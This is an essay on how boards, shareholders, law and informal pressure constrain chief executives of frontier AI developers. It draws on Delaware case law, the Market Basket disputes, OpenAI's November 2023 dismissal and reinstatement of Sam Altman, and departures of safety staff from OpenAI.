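# How boards, trust and informal pressure constrain the chief executives of frontier AI developers

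## How a company's chief executive is held to account

The chief executive of a frontier developer, a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability, has a large say in which systems the company trains, when it releases them and how much it spends on making them safe. Sam Altman holds the post at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. Some of the restraints on them are legal. A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive, shareholders can replace the board, and sometimes a state official or a shareholder can sue. The rest is informal accountability, meaning consequences that do not depend on a legal right, such as the loss of staff, funding, partners or reputation.

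### Who hires and who fires

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's rules matter most here. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board directs a company's business unless the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding document) provides otherwise. Officers such as the chief executive hold their posts on terms set by the board or the company's bylaws. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026), a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery about a supermarket chain, the judge J. Travis Laster repeated the common saying that a board's most important task is to "hire, monitor, and fire the CEO".

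The board can dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders with a majority of the votes can remove directors, ordinarily without giving a reason. Directors cannot remove each other, a rule that Delaware's Court of Chancery restated in 2010, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. Shareholders also cannot appoint officers themselves. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) describes a case in which the court struck down a majority shareholder's attempt to do so. An owner who wants a new chief executive therefore has to install new directors, who may not agree to the change. If the board dismisses a chief executive who is also a director, that person can stay on the board until shareholders act.

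Companies can make it harder for shareholders to change the board. Some divide their directors into three groups with staggered terms, so that only a third of the seats come up for election each year. Shareholders can then remove a director early only for cause, unless the certificate of incorporation allows removal without cause. The certificate can also let the holders of one class of shares elect particular directors, whom only that class can remove without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust depends on this arrangement, with trustees holding special shares that let them elect directors, as its designers Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

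### Why courts seldom step in

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of loyalty and a duty of care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company's benefit instead of their own, and it rules out breaking the law for profit. Care means informing themselves before they decide. Delaware courts find a breach of care only where directors were grossly negligent. A company's certificate of incorporation may exempt directors from paying damages for breaches of care, but not for breaches of loyalty.

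A judge reviewing a challenge to a board's decision normally starts from the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the challenger disproves part of that, the judge asks only whether the decision was rational. Laster quoted an earlier ruling that called this "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates". *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, includes hiring and firing executives among the decisions the rule covers. It explains that sensible shareholders would not want directors to avoid reasonable risks for fear of hindsight. The protection can fall away if a majority of the directors have a personal stake in the outcome, and they then generally have to prove to the court that the transaction was fair.

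Laster's supermarket case shows how far courts defer to a board that dismisses its chief executive. Arthur T. Demoulas profitably ran Market Basket, a New England chain with ninety stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue, and believed that a company has "only one boss". His three sisters, who together controlled a majority of the votes, spent about five years placing three outside directors on the five-member board. The new directors asked for budgets, spending plans and a say in who would succeed him, but got very little. In spring 2025 they heard rumours that his lieutenants were planning a staff walkout, so they suspended and later dismissed him. Demoulas argued in court that they had acted in bad faith, for the sisters' benefit. Laster accepted that he was a good operator but upheld the dismissal, because independent directors could rationally conclude that his resistance to oversight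 endangered the company.

The same rule protects a board that leaves a chief executive alone. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing airliner at 15,000 feet because factory workers had not put its bolts back. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. This was a derivative suit, in which shareholders press a claim that belongs to the company, so they must either ask the board to bring it first or show that the directors could not judge such a request impartially. Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. The shareholders needed facts suggesting an "intentional dereliction of duty", in the words of Boeing's own lawyers (Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*). Instead, they had many safety reports that the board had received and management had responded to.

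So a shareholder who thinks a board is too soft on a reckless chief executive will rarely get a court to intervene. That seems unlikely to change soon, because Delaware has little reason to become stricter. Other states have been trying to attract companies by arguing that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026).

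### Ten votes a share

If courts mostly defer to boards, a chief executive's accountability depends heavily on who elects the board. A shareholder's voting power, meaning their share of the votes cast, can differ from the share of the company they own. Under a dual-class arrangement, some shares carry more votes than others, usually to keep founders in control.

Take a company with 100 shares. The founder owns 14 of them, each with ten votes, and everyone else owns 86 shares with one vote each. The founder casts 140 votes and the others cast 86, so the founder has 140 of 226 votes, or 62%. In general, a founder who owns a fraction *f* of the shares, at ten votes each, has this fraction of the votes:

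10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*)

That exceeds one half when *f* is above one eleventh, or about 9.1%. The founder in the example could therefore let the company issue 53 new one-vote shares to investors, increasing the total number of shares by more than half, and still outvote all other shareholders combined.

When a founder who controls the shareholder vote is also the chief executive, the directors supervise the person who elects them. They can still vote to dismiss the founder, and they owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders. But the founder can replace them with directors who will reverse the decision. A listed company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors is called a controlled company, and it may skip some stock-exchange rules on board independence.

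### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must serve its stated purpose, and they often choose their own successors, so a majority can vote out a dissenter. Debra Turner was one of five directors of a California charitable foundation, and in May 2017 she sued the other four over a legal settlement. At the board election that November, the four nominated and seconded one another. Nobody nominated Turner, and she lost her seat. The California Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that she could continue the suit, partly because directors could otherwise end a case by removing the colleague who brought it.

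In California, a breach of a charity's purpose can be challenged in court by the nonprofit itself (or a member on its behalf), its officers and directors, anyone with a property or contractual interest in the assets, and the state attorney general or someone the attorney general authorises. An ordinary member of the public may not sue without that authorisation. The California Government Code's *Section 12598* (2024) gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In practice, if insiders keep quiet, enforcement depends on whether the state attorney general has the time and the will to act.

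A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's commercial company. Directors may turn down profit for the sake of the public purpose, but the form does very little to make them do so. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people whom the public purpose is meant to help. A director who is informed and has no conflict of interest satisfies the law unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve the decision. The company must report on its public purpose at least every two years, but only to its shareholders.

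Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares. In a private company worth $500 billion, that is a $10 billion stake. For a listed company the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so a stock-market listing would give thousands more investors standing to sue. But those investors might sue because they think the company sacrificed too much profit, and the statute protects directors from that complaint as well.

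Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026. A privately held public benefit corporation had raised money from two existing investors on terms that would increase their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal. The court held that directors of such a company need not seek only the best price for shareholders, even when they sell control, and dismissed the suit. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that these boards should have "significant protection and flexibility".

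### Exit and voice

The standard vocabulary for informal pressure comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). Departures harm the organisation, but managers learn more about what is wrong from people who complain. Managers can ignore complaints, though they are less likely to if the people complaining might really leave. When those who care most about quality leave first, however, the organisation loses its best critics.

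Researchers at a frontier developer can resign over safety (exit) or sign an internal letter (voice). Investors can refuse to fund the next round, and suppliers of computing power can withhold the chips and data centres needed to train a large model. Journalists make exit and voice more damaging to the company by publicising them. A public promise gives all these people a standard for judging the chief executive, although few promises are enforceable in court. Statements to investors are an exception, since securities law governs them. A separate shareholder suit under that law, which Boeing is still defending, survived a motion to dismiss, as Justice Zurn noted in an opinion published by the Delaware Courts.

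This pressure need not encourage caution. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that capital on this scale is a bet on speed and will keep the companies from slowing down. This seems right about the incentive, though it doesn't establish how hard any particular investor would push. A chief executive who wanted to delay a model might have more to fear from investors than one who rushed it out.

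Informal pressure can also restore a chief executive whom a board has fired. Demoulas's 2025 dismissal from Market Basket was his second. In June 2014 an earlier board fired him for withholding information and refusing to meet its members. Employees walked out, customers stayed away, and many suppliers refused to fill orders. The stores closed, and the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and nearly went bankrupt. By August Demoulas and his sisters had agreed to pay $1.6 billion to buy out the cousins who had backed the firing, and he returned to running the company. The board's legal position had been sound throughout. The uprising was not entirely spontaneous, since Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if he were fired. OpenAI's directors also faced a staff revolt when they dismissed Altman in November 2023,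 and they took him back within days.

### What the board gets to know

Outside directors usually have other work and meet a few times a year. Most of what they know about the company comes from the chief executive, whom they are supposed to supervise. Delaware law allows for this by protecting directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. Directors are still expected under that law to read the reports critically, but they cannot do so if they never receive them.

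Market Basket's board received an annual budget from 2019 to 2021 because the company's lenders required one. Once the company had repaid the loan, Demoulas, the chief executive, stopped providing it. The outside directors learned about new property purchases when the public did. Demoulas's personal lawyer generally drafted the minutes of their meetings and testified to writing them in a way that protected management. Demoulas did not need a majority of the votes to do any of this. A board in that position keeps its full legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it may learn late that it has reason to, and it then has to persuade staff and investors that the information it was denied mattered.

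Courts take notice when a board has no reliable way of hearing bad news. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes how a judge let an oversight claim go ahead because Teligent, a drug company, allegedly left managers to decide whether and when to report compliance problems to the board. Boeing's directors won largely because they had the reporting system that Teligent's allegedly lacked. But this duty only requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up such a system and attend to it, and it cannot make a chief executive candid about what matters most.

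Rosenbacke and colleagues say that control over an AI system exists only where an identifiable person can notice serious trouble, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and undo the result, and would face consequences for failing to act. They call a power to stop the system "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. Much the same test works for chief executives. It involves finding out who could say no to them, what those people knew, whether they acted, and whether their decision held. Market Basket's directors dismissed Demoulas in 2014 and again in 2025, knowing both times that he was keeping things from them, but only the 2025 dismissal held.

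## OpenAI, November 2023: the board dismisses Sam Altman and takes him back

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The board had full legal power to dismiss him, as a later outside review confirmed. It reversed its decision because almost everyone the company depended on either sided with Altman or came to think that OpenAI would collapse without him.

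### Six directors and no shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman, Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever among its founders. It needed more money than donors were giving, so from 2019 it set up for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity to investors and grant it to staff. The nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation and had a duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Investors accepted a profit cap of up to a hundred times their investment, and OpenAI's website advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts. Microsoft invested about $13 billion, but neither it nor any other large investor had power on the board,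 as Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis.

Altman had no special shares to protect him from dismissal. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, he said that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important.

Two other insiders sat on the board with Altman: Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair, and Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three directors, who worked elsewhere and held no equity, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The outsiders had three of the six votes, so they needed Sutskever's to reach the majority required to dismiss anyone.

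Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to his October 2025 testimony in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He said it had not seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November the four signed a document ending Altman's employment and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Altman and Brockman from the board, which they could do because OpenAI was a nonprofit.

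### What the directors knew, and how they knew it

In its announcement, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work, but it gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). Most of the detail came out years later through a lawsuit that Musk, by then the owner of a competing AI company, brought over OpenAI's departure from its charitable purpose. The case went before a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

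Toner told the jury by video that there was no single cause and that the board had seen "a pattern of behavior" relating to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The allegations Field lists include lies or omissions about OpenAI's safety processes, Altman's ownership of its startup fund and the release of products such as ChatGPT. McCauley joined the board in 2018, cautiously optimistic about a structure meant to resist investor pressure. That structure worked only if management kept the board informed, and she testified to "real doubts" about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them. She also described "repeated crisis events" and complaints from senior staff, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site.

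Sutskever wrote the longest version of the case against Altman, a 52-page memo. He had been talking to the three outside directors about Altman, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever opened the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

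Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever's answers to OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, in his deposition showed that he had checked very little of the memo. He had written, for example, that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never asked that executive about it. The memo named several people the board might want to talk to. Sutskever spoke to none of those Eddy asked about, and he could not recall the directors discussing whether to. He said it "didn't occur to me", and added that he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters.

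This makes the memo weak evidence by itself, but Murati has since repeated some of its main complaints under oath. She testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had also complained before the board asked her about him. Field describes a document from September 2022 in which Murati complained of "constant panic" and shifting priorities, and asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly. She apparently gave it to him at the time.

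The most serious specific allegation is that Altman was untruthful about whether a new model needed to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board, which reviewed risky releases. Murati testified to this, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. In his memo, Sutskever had made the same accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, alleging that Altman had lied to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, another executive. Under questioning, Sutskever said that he had never asked Kwon, that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and that he realised in hindsight he had not known whether Altman was for or against it. So the allegation rests mainly on Murati's word. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that if the facts were as they described them, a nonprofit's board could not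 tolerate the conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026). He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" for which the directors had given him hardly any justification, according to Quartz (2026). Some of his supporters suspected that the real motive was ideological. Chris Lehane, a communications strategist who advised him that weekend, has insisted it was a coup by effective altruists, followers of a movement for doing as much good as possible, many of whom fear that AI could be catastrophic. Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor who sat on Microsoft's board, called around to find out whether Altman had done something like embezzlement or sexual harassment, and found nothing.

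Toner's own seat had also been in dispute. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave, and supported the idea at least once. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, the board would have split three to three. That probably gave the four directors opposed to Altman a reason to hurry, although Sutskever attributes the rush to the board's inexperience.

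### From Friday to Tuesday

Altman was in Las Vegas to watch Formula 1 when Sutskever asked him to join the directors on a video call. Sutskever then read out a brief statement telling him that he no longer worked for OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the dismissal only moments before it happened. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that a director should have contacted Microsoft first, and he called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

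The board had announced that Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job, and he quit the same day. Three more people resigned that night, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to a running update in SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

Thrive Capital, a venture-capital firm, had been about to close a tender offer in which investors would buy shares from OpenAI employees. The offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees cash out millions of dollars. Thrive put the deal on hold within hours of the dismissal and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned.

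Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" in his house, where lawyers worked and public-relations advisers joined by phone. The directors said little in public. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees about an "evil coup".

The executive team told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission, and he disagreed. The directors also briefly considered a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other. He remembered a call in which Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited about the idea but raised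 practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. He had been "very unhappy" about the proposal, while the other directors seemed much more open to it.

By Sunday Murati was working for Altman's return. Field, drawing on the trial exhibits, describes the 78 text messages the two exchanged between early that evening and Monday morning. D'Angelo was trying to find a board that everyone could accept, but Altman and Nadella rejected what he proposed. During the night Murati wrote to Altman, "Sam this is very bad". The directors had explained their reasons to her and would not change their minds. They wanted a new chief executive immediately, but not her, and picked Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. In a statement that Sunday they stood by the dismissal and said Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

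Microsoft had made a backup plan almost as soon as the board acted to absorb OpenAI's top executives and much of its talent, according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft now announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there, and that OpenAI's employees could join them. In an open letter to the board, OpenAI's staff threatened to resign and take up Microsoft's offer. More than 750 people signed within days, by Field's count, and press reports put the workforce at about 770. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had read Altman the notice of his dismissal three days earlier, also signed.

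On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Altman had demanded that the directors who dismissed him resign. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, but D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined the board. Altman and Brockman stayed off it for the time being. The departing directors had insisted on an outside investigation into the allegations against Altman.

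The old board formally appointed the new one, as Altman points out, but he had a large part in choosing it. At the trial, Musk's lawyer produced texts from that weekend in which Altman, Nadella and Taylor discussed a board that would suit all three of them, with Taylor on it. *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports Altman's reply that he needed such reassurance before he would "run back into a burning building". Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. Nadella testified that OpenAI's board could have ignored him, according to GeekWire. The board was legally free to do so, but it would have been difficult while he was offering jobs to the company's whole staff.

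### A review without a published report

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board, on which Taylor and Summers sat, hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

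WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman had led to the dismissal. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. (In their announcement, they had referred to "a deliberative review process".) They had believed that dismissing him would ease management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company. WilmerHale also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners.

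The board then declared its full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board. It also elected three more directors, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers.

The findings are less favourable to Altman than the board's reaction might suggest. WilmerHale judged that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, so the directors did act because they thought he was not candid with them. The published summary does not settle whether they were right. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" is also a weak defence, because a board may dismiss a chief executive whose conduct falls well short of requiring it.

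The later trial testimony does not contradict WilmerHale's finding about safety, but it does suggest that the directors distrusted what Altman told people about safety as well as about other things. A director who believes that the chief executive misreported a safety approval may object to the dishonesty without thinking that the model is dangerous. This is roughly how Toner and McCauley described their position. Even Murati, who testified about the approval, called her concerns "completely management related".

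OpenAI has published only the summary. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted on the day the summary came out that it did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. In Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow, an investigative reporter, contrasts the review, which produced no written report, with the published investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which both collapsed after accounting scandals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the review "mostly fake" in *OpenAI #16*, arguing that it concentrated on narrow claims of possible criminality and looked for a way to acquit Altman.

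"Mostly fake" seems too strong for an inquiry that interviewed Sutskever and other former directors and upheld their right to act. But the arrangement did invite suspicion. While negotiating his return, Altman had texted Nadella to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor handling the investigation. When Taylor was a candidate for an earlier seat, McCauley had worried that he would be too deferential to Altman, but Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. Outsiders cannot judge the lawyers' thoroughness without seeing their findings. The public learned far more about the grounds for the dismissal from Musk's lawsuit than from the review that the departing directors had asked for.

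### Why the dismissal did not hold

A common explanation for Altman's return is that the directors botched his dismissal, and much of the evidence supports this. They had unverified allegations, a successor who did not support them, and no plan for dealing with staff or investors. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

Losing Murati's support may have hurt the directors most. She had supplied much of their evidence and, as interim chief executive, was the person staff would look to for an explanation. Field reports Toner's testimony that Murati did not want the post unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner complained that Murati's support would have legitimized it. She said Murati waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati never told her team that her conversations with the directors had contributed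 to the dismissal. The directors seem not to have settled this with her before they acted, which was a serious oversight.

The directors' secrecy before the dismissal is easier to defend. If they had interviewed a dozen witnesses or consulted Microsoft, Altman would probably have found out, and they needed every one of their votes to remove him. But once they had dismissed him, that reason for secrecy was gone. On legal advice, they limited their first public message to the charge that he had not been candid, and Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from directors about the specifics. Their lack of preparation probably made the dismissal harder to explain, since a board can hardly publish accusations it has not checked.

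Employees also had a lot of money at stake. During the crisis, some investors considered valuing their OpenAI equity at zero. After Altman's return, the share sale went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of about $80 billion, compared with $29 billion the year before, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Ignoring dilution, an employee whose shares had been worth $1 million at the earlier valuation now had shares worth about $2.8 million and could sell some of them.

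Some people signed for reasons other than money. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity. He changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed, and he said the same fear had led him to complain about Altman, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Murati still believed her criticisms of Altman but backed his return because she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk" of falling apart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

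For the same reason, the number of signatures is poor evidence of loyalty to Altman. Many employees clearly wanted him back, and hundreds joined an online campaign of heart emojis and the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". But colleagues also called people who hesitated and implored them to sign. By Monday, anyone who wanted OpenAI to survive had a reason to sign, whatever they thought of Altman.

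Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign credible. People who resign in protest usually have to look for new jobs separately and give up their projects, but OpenAI's employees could move to Microsoft together, keep working on similar systems and keep the same boss. Nadella testified that in making the offer he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that without Microsoft's servers OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed".

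The offer also meant that the collapse of OpenAI would not have stopped the work. Altman and most of the researchers would have continued it inside Microsoft, a listed company with no duty to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its shareholders. This undermined the best argument for holding out, which was that a nonprofit's directors might reasonably prefer no company to one that has abandoned its mission. Toner appears to have had this argument in mind.

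The timing fits this explanation. In texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". By Tuesday, with Microsoft's offer public and nearly the whole staff threatening to accept it, the directors had given in. Sutskever's change of side does not explain this by itself, because the other three directors could still have outvoted him. But Murati may have described the directors unfairly, and so much happened in those two days that it is hard to be confident about any single cause.

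### The argument from "amoral drift"

Some legal scholars think the board would have been in trouble even with better preparation. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" when writing about listed companies. If a company gives up some profit to avoid polluting, a bidder who plans to drop this policy can offer shareholders more than the current price. Each small shareholder knows their own decision will not determine the outcome, so they sell, even if they would prefer the company to stay clean. Directors who see this coming abandon the policy themselves so that no bidder can displace them.

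OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to protect their missions by limiting shareholders' power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the threat came instead from employees and from the technology companies that supply computing power. Both developers pay employees partly in equity and have taken large investments from these suppliers. Staff and suppliers who receive fixed payments tend to prefer a stable company, because they gain little if a risk succeeds and may lose a lot if it fails. Equity gives them a share of the gains, so they come to want profit as much as an investor does, and unlike an investor, they can cripple the company by leaving. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" and suggests that OpenAI's board misjudged their power partly because it was so far removed from them.

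The chapter is convincing about who had power over OpenAI in November 2023, but less so about profit as the motive, which it acknowledges is speculation. If WilmerHale was right, the directors had not dismissed Altman for commercialising too fast, so employees who wanted him back were not necessarily choosing profit over the mission, and Campbell thought she was protecting the mission. The new board is somewhat better evidence of drift. People mostly from government and the technology industry replaced directors focused on AI safety, and Campbell testified that the newcomers lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

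Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have a built-in conflict that may be unmanageable. The companies raise billions from investors who want profit, then let self-appointed individuals decide how much of it to sacrifice for humanity. Fried and Reiter trace the conflict to this power to override investors, whereas *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* would extend the power to cover everyone with a financial stake.

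That chapter offers two remedies but expresses doubts about both. A company could grant employees more shares if it meets safety targets, but somebody would have to measure safety, and some harms might appear long after the shares had been granted. Alternatively, it could pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds that it need not repay if it achieves its social goals, but few investors would buy enough of these bonds to fund a frontier developer.

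The directors might still have won if they had handled the dismissal better. Outside pressure does not always defeat a board, since Market Basket's second dismissal of Demoulas held after its first had failed. The comparison is limited, because no competitor was offering to hire the supermarket's entire workforce.

The directors' best chance of making the dismissal last was probably on the first day, when Murati agreed with much of their case and Nadella was asking for reasons. If she had defended the decision to the staff that Friday, and the directors had given Nadella a few examples they had checked themselves, fewer people might have rallied to Altman and Microsoft might have been slower to offer him a job. But Thrive suspended the share sale within hours, and Nadella had commercial reasons to keep Altman whatever the board told him. Better preparation would have improved the directors'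 chances, though perhaps not enough. It would also have meant telling more people beforehand, and Sutskever already believed that Altman would shut the discussions down if he heard about them.

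## OpenAI, 2020 to 2024: staff who left and the agreements that kept them silent

The staff revolt of November 2023 succeeded because nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave together. People who disagreed with Altman usually left a few at a time, and until May 2024 many of them signed an exit contract that forbade them to criticise the company or reveal the contract's terms.

### The group that founded Anthropic

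Dario Amodei led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. Around the end of 2020 he left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. He quit to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023).

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal interviewed people at both companies for a 2026 account, republished by To Vima, and found quarrels over power and credit as well as safety. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman accepted. Amodei then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him if they ever thought he was doing a bad job. In early 2020 Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and said he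 had heard this from another executive. Daniela called the executive into the room. The executive said she had no idea what Altman was talking about, and Altman then denied having said it.

When Altman asked him to stay, Amodei said he would do so only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. A head of research who reports to the directors can tell them things the chief executive would rather they didn't know, which would have helped OpenAI's board in 2023.

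In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which study AI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. So the disagreement about OpenAI's purpose was real, but it is hard to say whether he would have left over it if he had got on with Brockman.

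The exit seems to have changed little about how OpenAI was run. Altman and Brockman kept their jobs, and OpenAI lost the people best placed to organise opposition to them, which is the risk Hirschman saw in exit. It also gained a competitor, which hired some later dissenters. By June 2026 Amodei was content to let customers and the public choose between the two companies, saying "We'll see who wins in the market," according to Business Today (2026).

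### The end of the superalignment team

In 2023 OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in mid-May 2024.

Sutskever did not publicly criticise the company, but Leike did in a series of posts on 17 May. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running update on the forum LessWrong, reproduces them. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and that he wanted them to put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparation for the next generations of models. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". A team member told TechCrunch that OpenAI often denied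 the team's requests for computing power.

OpenAI disbanded the team that week and reassigned some of its members, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on the team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was merging it into other teams, so some of the research probably continued. Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned the night the board dismissed Altman, replaced Sutskever as chief scientist. Altman said he regretted Leike's departure and acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do.

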